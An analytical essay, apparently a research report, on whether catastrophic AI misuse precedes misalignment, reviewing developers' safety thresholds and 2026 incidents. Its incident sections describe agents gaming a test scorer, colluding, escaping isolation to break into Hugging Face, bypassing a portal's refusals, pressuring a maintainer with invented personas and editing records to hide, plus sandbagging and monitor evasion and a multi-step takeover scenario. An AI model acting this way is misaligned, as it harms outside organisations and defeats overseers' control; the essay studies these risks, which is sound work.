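Developers have to judge from tests like these whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all strengthened safeguards because a model could help people make weapons, or because they couldn't rule that out. As of early October 2026, none of them seems to have declared that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This appears to fit the claimed order, but how strongly it supports that order depends on what the companies had established and where they had set their thresholds.

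### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 safeguards are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 that month without having determined that the model needed it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below one. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but the company saw a growing risk that its next models would. It wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became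 necessary, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

The new safeguards were narrow. Automated classifiers check what users and the model write and block help with long CBRN projects, but they don't address anything unrelated to those weapons. The more than 100 security measures mainly protect the model's trained parameters from theft. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes a file as large as a model hard to steal unnoticed. That limit would also slow a misaligned model trying to send out a copy of itself, though Anthropic describes it as a defence against theft.

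OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so. OpenAI treated it as High anyway because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several improvements that each look minor can together push a model past it.

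The seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought it answered biology questions about as well as a specialist. They also found errors that could have set a semi-experienced user back by months, and thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills. OpenAI rated the agent below High for cyber operations and saw no improvement on tasks relevant to AI research. It later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, again as a precaution.

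Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets an alert threshold below each one to flag when a model may be getting close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in August 2025, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. To reach the critical level, a model must substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google said it needed more study to tell whether Deep Think had reached that level, and added safeguards as a precaution. It also pointed out that a real attack is prone to failure and requires restricted materials and specialised skills.

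So in 2025 none of the three companies had established that its model could help a novice carry out a catastrophic attack, but each had found that it could no longer confidently rule this out. That summer, Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than those without it. This result is consistent with the companies having taken precautions early.

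### Where the companies put their thresholds

Developers designed these frameworks partly around the claimed order. In an early version of its policy, Anthropic expected AI to increase the risk of deliberate catastrophes first through non-state attackers, and made biological weapons the first thing to test for. The policy in force in 2025 also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This threshold concerns autonomy, but it measures a skill useful to the company rather than whether the model would turn against anyone.

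OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). In biology, the attacker is a person at both the High and Critical thresholds. High concerns a novice using a known pathogen, and Critical concerns an expert developing a new one.

The cyber thresholds are less clearly about misuse. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. It counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. At the Critical level, a person needs to contribute little besides the goal, and a misaligned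 model could pursue a goal of its own.

Misalignment has a less settled place in developers' safeguard decisions. *ChatGPT Agent*, a LessWrong post on that release, criticises OpenAI for leaving it ambiguous which abilities would trigger safeguards against misalignment. It says autonomy appears to be the main one, but that OpenAI doesn't seem to measure it. Google went further in version 2.0 of its framework, which had two levels for what it called instrumental reasoning, concerning a model's ability to deceive its overseers. A model reaches the lower level when it needs automated monitoring and the higher one when such monitoring is no longer enough. Google DeepMind has since set separate thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, but its report on Gemini 3 Pro called its approach to misalignment "exploratory", while listing CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning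 research and harmful manipulation as established areas.

Most companies published thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. One of the few people to set out his reasons was Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A tripwire is a capability threshold that comes with a commitment to delay the model, if necessary, until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky proposed six:

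- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a team of top experts
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
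- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it

Five of the six are mainly about what people could do with AI. Misalignment comes up mostly under AI research, where Karnofsky worries that rapid, automated progress could produce AI systems with dangerous goals before anyone knows how to detect them.

The selection criteria explain much of this. A tripwire had to involve a plausible threat that would be hard to guard against, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It had to be specific enough to guide the design of a test, and it had to be an ability that "might emerge relatively soon", by which Karnofsky mostly meant one that some human experts already have and could use remotely. He mentioned planning, coordination and evading oversight as possible further tripwires, and noted that tests of AI research partly cover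 them.

Karnofsky chose the dangers on his list partly for being near, so it naturally contains those he thinks are near. He is also not an independent check on the companies. He drew up the list after talking to corporate teams that work on thresholds, as well as to government institutes and outside experts, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. He presents the list as a sketch that further analysis might overturn.

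### Astra and Opus 5.5

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. This finding was firmer than those of 2025 because OpenAI now believed the model had the relevant ability, whereas before it had only been unable to rule it out.

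The evidence was also firmer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's security experts tested Astra on real, widely used software. They monitored it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. It also got past the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

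An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involved finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to decide how many were enough and how well defended they had to be.

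To test Astra's AI research ability, OpenAI asked it to track down 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI uses as an indication of High ability. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability. Astra was also better than its predecessor at improving the training of a small language model, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it can design and run training at the frontier.

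Also in September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers help with new kinds. OpenAI likewise rated Astra High but not Critical in biology. The table compares the results for three models that their developers tested both for help with weapons and for AI research.

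| Area | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution | Alert threshold reached; critical level undetermined | High |
| Cyber operations | Below High | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached | Critical |
| AI research | No improvement over earlier models | Critical level not reached | Below the indicative score for High on the debugging test |

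### How far this supports the order

The decisions favour the claim that misuse comes first. Three competing companies with different tests all warned about weapons before they warned about AI research. If the precautions of May 2025 were justified, at least 16 months passed between the first model that may have been able to help a novice with a biological weapon and any model that could automate AI research. Automating research is still some way short of taking over the world, so the gap before takeover should be longer, unless automating research makes AI progress very fast.

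The companies' frameworks would probably have produced this result even if the claim were false, though. Suppose models crossed Karnofsky's six tripwires in a completely random order. The first one crossed would be about misuse 5 times out of 6, simply because he wrote five tripwires about misuse. The first three would all be about misuse with probability

5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 1/2

If the claim's truth guaranteed that models would cross misuse tripwires first, seeing them cross three before the one on AI research would double the odds that the claim is true. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 67% confident. Even that overstates the evidence, because two of the misuse tripwires concern cyber operations and two concern chemical and biological weapons, so models will tend to cross them in pairs.

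Some thresholds are also much harder to reach than others. Karnofsky's tripwire for basic weapons is an AI system that can advise one college-educated person as well as a human expert could. His tripwire for AI research is a system that can do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at a similar cost, or speed up progress dramatically. If he had set it at usefully assisting a junior researcher, models would have reached it long ago. Deep Think scored 0.96 on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks on which a strong human-written solution scores 1, and was still below Google's threshold for machine-learning research.

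A defender of the claim can reply that the thresholds should be unequal, because each should be set where a catastrophe becomes possible, and if takeover requires more ability, its threshold should be higher. That seems fair, but then the support for the order comes from the arguments for setting the thresholds there, which are the arguments about what an attacker contributes. The companies' decisions add only that models have reached the lower thresholds and not yet the higher ones.

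The companies also seem to have required less proof in biology than in AI research. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology because it was close to the threshold and the consequences of being wrong were severe. When Astra came close to solving the debugging test, OpenAI reported that it was below the AI research threshold. A company equally cautious in both areas might have declared that threshold reached sooner. Karnofsky's alternative condition for AI research, a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024, also leaves room for judgment, since the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic may or may not count as dramatic.

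Counting only crossed thresholds misses some worrying findings about misalignment, because no threshold covers them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company reads to catch bad behaviour. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI lists these results as a trend to investigate, whereas under Google's framework they would bear directly on whether automated monitoring was still adequate. The results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do, and in OpenAI's tests it respected security restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

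When a company says a model has crossed a threshold, it is judging what the model can do, not reporting an observed harm. The judgment rests on attacks that worked against real software in a laboratory for cyber operations, and mostly on exams, written plans and expert opinion for biology. Karnofsky suggests judging practical tests against a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. For biological weapons, this might be an AI system walking an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Even a model that passed might not enable an attack in the real world. Because companies add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, a year without an attack doesn't show that they were wrong to worry.

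The results could still have gone against the claimed order. Google's test of Deep Think is the most useful example because it measured help with weapons and the ability to deceive overseers together in the same model. Deep Think passed 3 of 11 challenges that test whether a model understands its own situation, and 1 of 4 that test whether it can act without being noticed. Good evidence against the order would have been a model that passed nearly all of them but knew too little about CBRN weapons to set off the alert. It would also have been good evidence if a company had declared that its models had automated AI research while trials still showed that they gave novices no help with biology.

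On OpenAI's scale, the company needed to protect the public from criminals using its models for cyber operations about seven months before it needed to protect them from a model's own actions. The reverse sequence would also have counted against the order, and Astra came closer to it than OpenAI's framework might suggest. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against cyber criminals since February, when it first treated a model as High. Astra's Critical rating then required the company to guard against both misuse and misaligned actions. Because that requirement covered use inside the company, OpenAI was monitoring Astra for misaligned actions before the public could use the model.

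## How misalignment could cause serious harm first

A developer always runs a new model before outsiders can use it. OpenAI, for example, was monitoring Astra for misaligned actions before anyone outside the company had access. For weeks or months, the most capable AI system in existence may run only inside the company that built it. If that system is misaligned, it can act while outside attackers have access only to weaker systems. Misalignment could then cause serious harm before misuse does, even if misuse requires less capable AI.

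### The developer's head start

Call the delay between a developer first running a model and attackers getting one as good the lag. A misaligned system gets its chance at takeover before attackers get theirs at catastrophic misuse if

lag > time AI systems take to get from the misuse level to the takeover level

On the invented scale used earlier, catastrophic misuse becomes possible at 40 points and takeover at 60. AISI estimated that an open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If developers also use a model internally for three months before releasing it, attackers who depend on open-weight models may get the same capabilities ten months after developers do. At 5 points a year, AI systems take four years to get from 40 to 60, so this delay hardly matters. Above 24 points a year, they take less than ten months, so takeover becomes possible before these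 attackers have a model capable of catastrophic misuse.

Attackers who can get past the safeguards on a company's public model wait only the three months, so for them the order reverses only if progress exceeds 80 points a year. A thief who copies the model from the developer's servers may not have to wait at all. So for takeover, this route requires very fast progress and a developer that is good at keeping thieves out.

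For harms that need only software, such as hacking into a company, the two levels are much closer together. In these cases, even a short lag gives a misaligned agent the first opportunity to cause harm, though it may have no reason to do so.

Safeguards against misuse also offer only limited protection against a misaligned system. Refusal training doesn't help when nobody has made a harmful request. Classifiers can block an attack whether a person or the model initiated it, but developers often switch them off during tests to measure a new model's full capabilities. A model's behavior also depends on its setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in one test of hacking skill, a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses.

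### Harm without takeover

A misaligned model would need much less ability to quietly sabotage a company's security or safety research than to carry out a takeover. If the model weakened the protection around its own trained parameters, and terrorists then stole them and used them in an attack, investigators would probably record the attack as misuse, even though misalignment contributed to it.

Redwood Research roughly estimates how bad such risks could get if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI systems that triple the speed of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold and 25% for systems that fully automate it. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the risk grows a hundredfold while AI is speeding up its own development, and a company might have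 only months to respond.

A misaligned system with a terrorist's skills could do as much damage as a terrorist, but it is less clear why it would. A terrorist sets out to kill people, whereas a system with some other goal does harm as a by-product of pursuing it, and few goals would involve mass killing. Damage to computer networks is much easier to imagine as a by-product, and this happened several times in 2026.

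### The incidents of 2026

The table covers four cases in which AI agents acted without authorisation on real systems. Most of the information comes from the organisations that ran the agents: OpenAI, Anthropic (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026) and AISI (*Incident Report*). The information on the Australian case comes from Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

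| Case | Scale | Harm found | What the agents were trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, Anthropic models, from April | 6 of 141,006 test runs | Passwords and similar credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of one company's data; malicious software run on 15 real systems | Solve hacking exercises |
| Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI agent, 18 June | One known break-in | Aggregate statistics and internal file names read; no sign of access to patient records | Research public spending on medicine |
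| Hugging Face, OpenAI models, July | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 of them attacking | Code run on 41 production servers; four private code repositories and limited internal data taken | Fool the scorer of a hacking test |
| AISI's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 25–28 July | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | No real-world harm found | Solve a hacking exercise |

The break-in at Hugging Face was the largest and best documented of these. In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way onto the internet.

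Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

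For several days nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a person was behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had produced them. It reported the intrusion to the police as it would any other. Five days after the public disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Ngo had described a similar situation, in which investigators who see only the break-in can't tell whether a criminal sent the agent or nobody did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive has since said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, which would rule out misuse.

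### Misalignment, mistake or poor containment

Containment was poor or deliberately loose in at least three of the four cases. That explains how an agent could reach a real victim, but not why it attacked. Whether an attack was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agent knew.

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were breaking their instructions, which allowed them to use only the intended flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal. Another hesitated to do unauthorized harm but continued after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop others from moving private data. Since some agents recognised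 the problem and declined, it is hard to argue that the situation was too confusing for the rest to understand, and their behaviour was misalignment in the sense used here.

OpenAI had also had several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alarm on 27 June led staff to a test whose agents were already using an improvised message board. According to the report, those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The company had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

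The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is more independent than OpenAI's account, but it has limits. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the records they examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The terms agreed with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question is probably the most important one for judging the risk of a catastrophe, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists it among those METR thinks such an investigation should cover.

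The Anthropic cases are closer to mistakes. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them with access. The models therefore had some reason to think that the real companies they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

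The three models reacted differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real:

- An internal research model concluded that it had broken into a real company, and stopped.
- Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
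- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued every time.

The internal model made a mistake and corrected it. Mythos 5 also made a mistake, though a suspiciously convenient one. Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse. Anthropic says the models that carried on did so because they assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two look like misalignment that began as a mistake.

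The Medicare case is uncertain because the public statements by OpenAI and the Australian government describe the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that it wrote files onto an internal server. A person who did this would have a hard time claiming not to have understood that they were being denied access, but the agent may have mistaken the refusals for a technical fault. The case is more worrying than its small effects suggest because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, whereas the agents in the other three cases were taking tests that called for hacking.

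AISI's case has the clearest signs of deception. In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in other runs too. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, so it may have covered its tracks while thinking it was in a game.

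These cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate should be higher because it deliberately gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts. Later agents in AISI's runs also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Even Anthropic's rate matters to a developer that runs its models hundreds of thousands of times.

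### What the incidents mean for the order

On one reading, these incidents don't contradict the claimed order. Nobody died, and the reported damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold in California's and New York's laws. Australia's deputy prime minister called the effect of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor". By comparison, a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

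The agents' motives also fall well short of what a takeover requires. They were trying to pass tests or answer a question. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack faded when many of the agents behind it stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because an outside process had ended their runs. A system seeking lasting control would presumably have prepared for that. The agents were also clumsy, and had earlier drawn attention to themselves by overloading one of OpenAI's servers until it failed.

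The other reading is that misaligned AI systems have already harmed real organisations, a danger that was hypothetical a few years ago, and did so with access that no outside attacker had. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and expects human attackers to copy the technique. If nobody had secretly used such a large, self-organising group before, misalignment came before misuse for this kind of attack, largely because internal models are ahead of public ones. AISI similarly concludes from its own case that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

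Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She describes how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group.
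3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls both the company and the development of later AI systems.
4. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those systems, and the group can use them to seize power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she isn't predicting a takeover in that time. The "50%" is an impression, not a measurement. It reflects how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived, but nobody knows how much of any of these a takeover would require. Her strongest point is that OpenAI's staff missed what the July agents were doing, even though the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide might not give such a clear warning.

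Going by the known dates, human attackers came first, but only slightly. GTG-1002, the spying group that used Claude to break into a handful of organisations, was active in September 2025, about seven months before the earliest of these incidents. The agents breached roughly as many organisations as the group did. But earlier attacks by agents may well have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found its April cases only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to search, and the two victims it had contacted hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI discovered the June break-in in August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions six other cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had revealed the week before.

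Spies and criminals also have a use for what they steal, whereas the agents were only looking for clues about a test. A human attacker with the same access could have done far more damage on purpose. This is the best reason to expect that deliberate attackers will still cause the first mass killing that involves AI.

The incidents therefore do little to challenge the claim that catastrophic misuse comes before takeover. They do more to challenge the assumption that misaligned systems won't cause a catastrophe in some other way in the meantime, at least if a billion dollars of damage counts as one. The July agents ended up at Hugging Face while looking for clues about their test. If their task had led them into a bank or a power company instead, equally capable agents might have done that much damage while pursuing only a better score.

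## Whether the period of high misuse risk ends

Misalignment can become the larger danger only if misuse risk falls, levels off or at least grows more slowly than misalignment risk. One reason to expect a fall is that each dangerous ability may leave people exposed only temporarily. Attackers get the ability before society has defences against it, but once those defences are in place, the same ability does much less harm.

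### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay for consumer hardware at a year or less. Misuse depends on a fixed level of performance, because someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model that is good enough for the job, whether or not better ones exist. So Toner expects that any attempt to keep such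 models from attackers forever will become steadily more intrusive and still fail.

She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when an ability becomes widely available, and evaluators can lengthen it by predicting the ability sooner, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She leaves AI takeover out of the argument because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

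*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that changing what AI systems can do is not enough, and that society also has to adapt to them. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, so greater resilience should shorten every period of high misuse risk, whereas a particular adaptation ends only one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and want most of the defence against misuse to be outside the model. They argued for this in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A safeguard inside a model fails as soon as attackers get a comparable model without it. Better software maintenance and tighter screening of orders for biological materials work whichever model the attacker uses, if any.

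Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and fixed faults faster. Nobody solved the problem by restricting computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have benefited more from them than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

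Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the change was painless, or that the next one will be. Their work on jobs gives a reason to worry about the defence they recommend. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it. A hospital that wants to defend itself has to go through that process, which they acknowledge an attacker can skip. If they are right, many defences will be slow too.

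### The length of one window

Suppose we count from the day a frontier model first has a dangerous ability. Then

exposure = time needed to build the defence − delay before attackers get the ability

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models overall. If a defence took a hypothetical 24 months, people would be exposed for 20 months, from month 4 to month 24.

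The four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open-weight models. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model, the gap is six months. Epoch thinks its method may still understate the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

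These figures are for general ability. For cyber operations, AISI's range of four to seven months is close to the six to seven months Epoch AI reported in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

A longer lag doesn't help much if the defence takes two years, since even a ten-month lag would leave people exposed for 14 months. Deliberate delays have so far been much shorter than ten months. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks helps someone with a list of flaws to fix, but makes little difference to a defence that takes years.

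### Overlapping windows

Misuse risk may not fall when one window closes. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every 12 months, and each takes 24 months to defend against. The first window is open from month 4 to month 24, the second from month 16 to month 36, and the third from month 28 to month 48. At least one window is always open from month 4 on, and from month 16 on, two are open for eight months of every 12.

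Once the pattern has settled, the average number of open windows is the exposure divided by the time between new abilities. The table shows how this average changes, with all times in months.

| Time to build a defence | Delay before attackers get the ability | Time between new abilities | Exposure | Average number of open windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |
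| 24 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |

The fourth row is the only one with any time when no window is open. If each open window adds one percentage point to yearly misuse risk, the risk in the first row keeps moving between 1% and 2%. Because every window eventually closes, misuse risk doesn't keep growing, so a growing misalignment risk could still overtake it.

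The result is worse if some windows never close. If society finds no defence against one in four new abilities, another window stays open permanently every four years. Each one adds a percentage point to the yearly risk, however well defences against the other abilities work.

Treating abilities as separate also makes defence look easier than it is, because an ability keeps improving after it first appears. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that time horizons for offensive cyber tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimated that open models trail the best models by 5.7 months, or about one doubling. If both figures held for two years, a defence that took that long to build and was designed against the best models at the start would face attackers using open models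 with time horizons about nine times as long.

Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if several new misuse threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. In that case, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

### Software can be patched

Computer security offers the best evidence that defenders can catch up. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. According to Anthropic, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. After getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

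Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has fixed it.) Until now, the company says, the realistic aim was to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them.

Software might favour defenders in the end. A browser contains a limited number of flaws at any one time, each fix removes one for good, and the maker can copy the fix to hundreds of millions of computers at almost no cost. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also sees some hope that cyber defence could keep up with AI-led attacks, or even outpace them, if people invest in it properly.

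But a fix protects only the people who have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the company's success partly to much better techniques for steering the models and filtering their results. Few hospitals have staff who could develop such techniques.

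People disagree about whether strong open-weight models shorten the time that weaker defenders are exposed. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since a company full of AI engineers can use a new defensive tool long before a hospital can. The period of high risk from cyber misuse will probably end for browsers and large technology companies well before it ends for hospitals, schools and small government agencies.

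### Nobody can patch a population

Amodei expects less from defences in biology. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across huge populations. Unless they respond extremely quickly, he argues, much of the damage will be done before they start. He thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence, but for now he regards preventing attacks as the main protection.

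He still wants better defences. His list, which overlaps with Toner's, includes early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccine development, better protective equipment, and air purification, for example with a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects rooms. Toner adds drugs and vaccines that each work against many pathogens. In the window model, general defences like these are far more useful than a vaccine against one disease, because they can be ready before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker will choose. But they take longer to put in place, since somebody has to install the equipment in buildings and stockpile masks.

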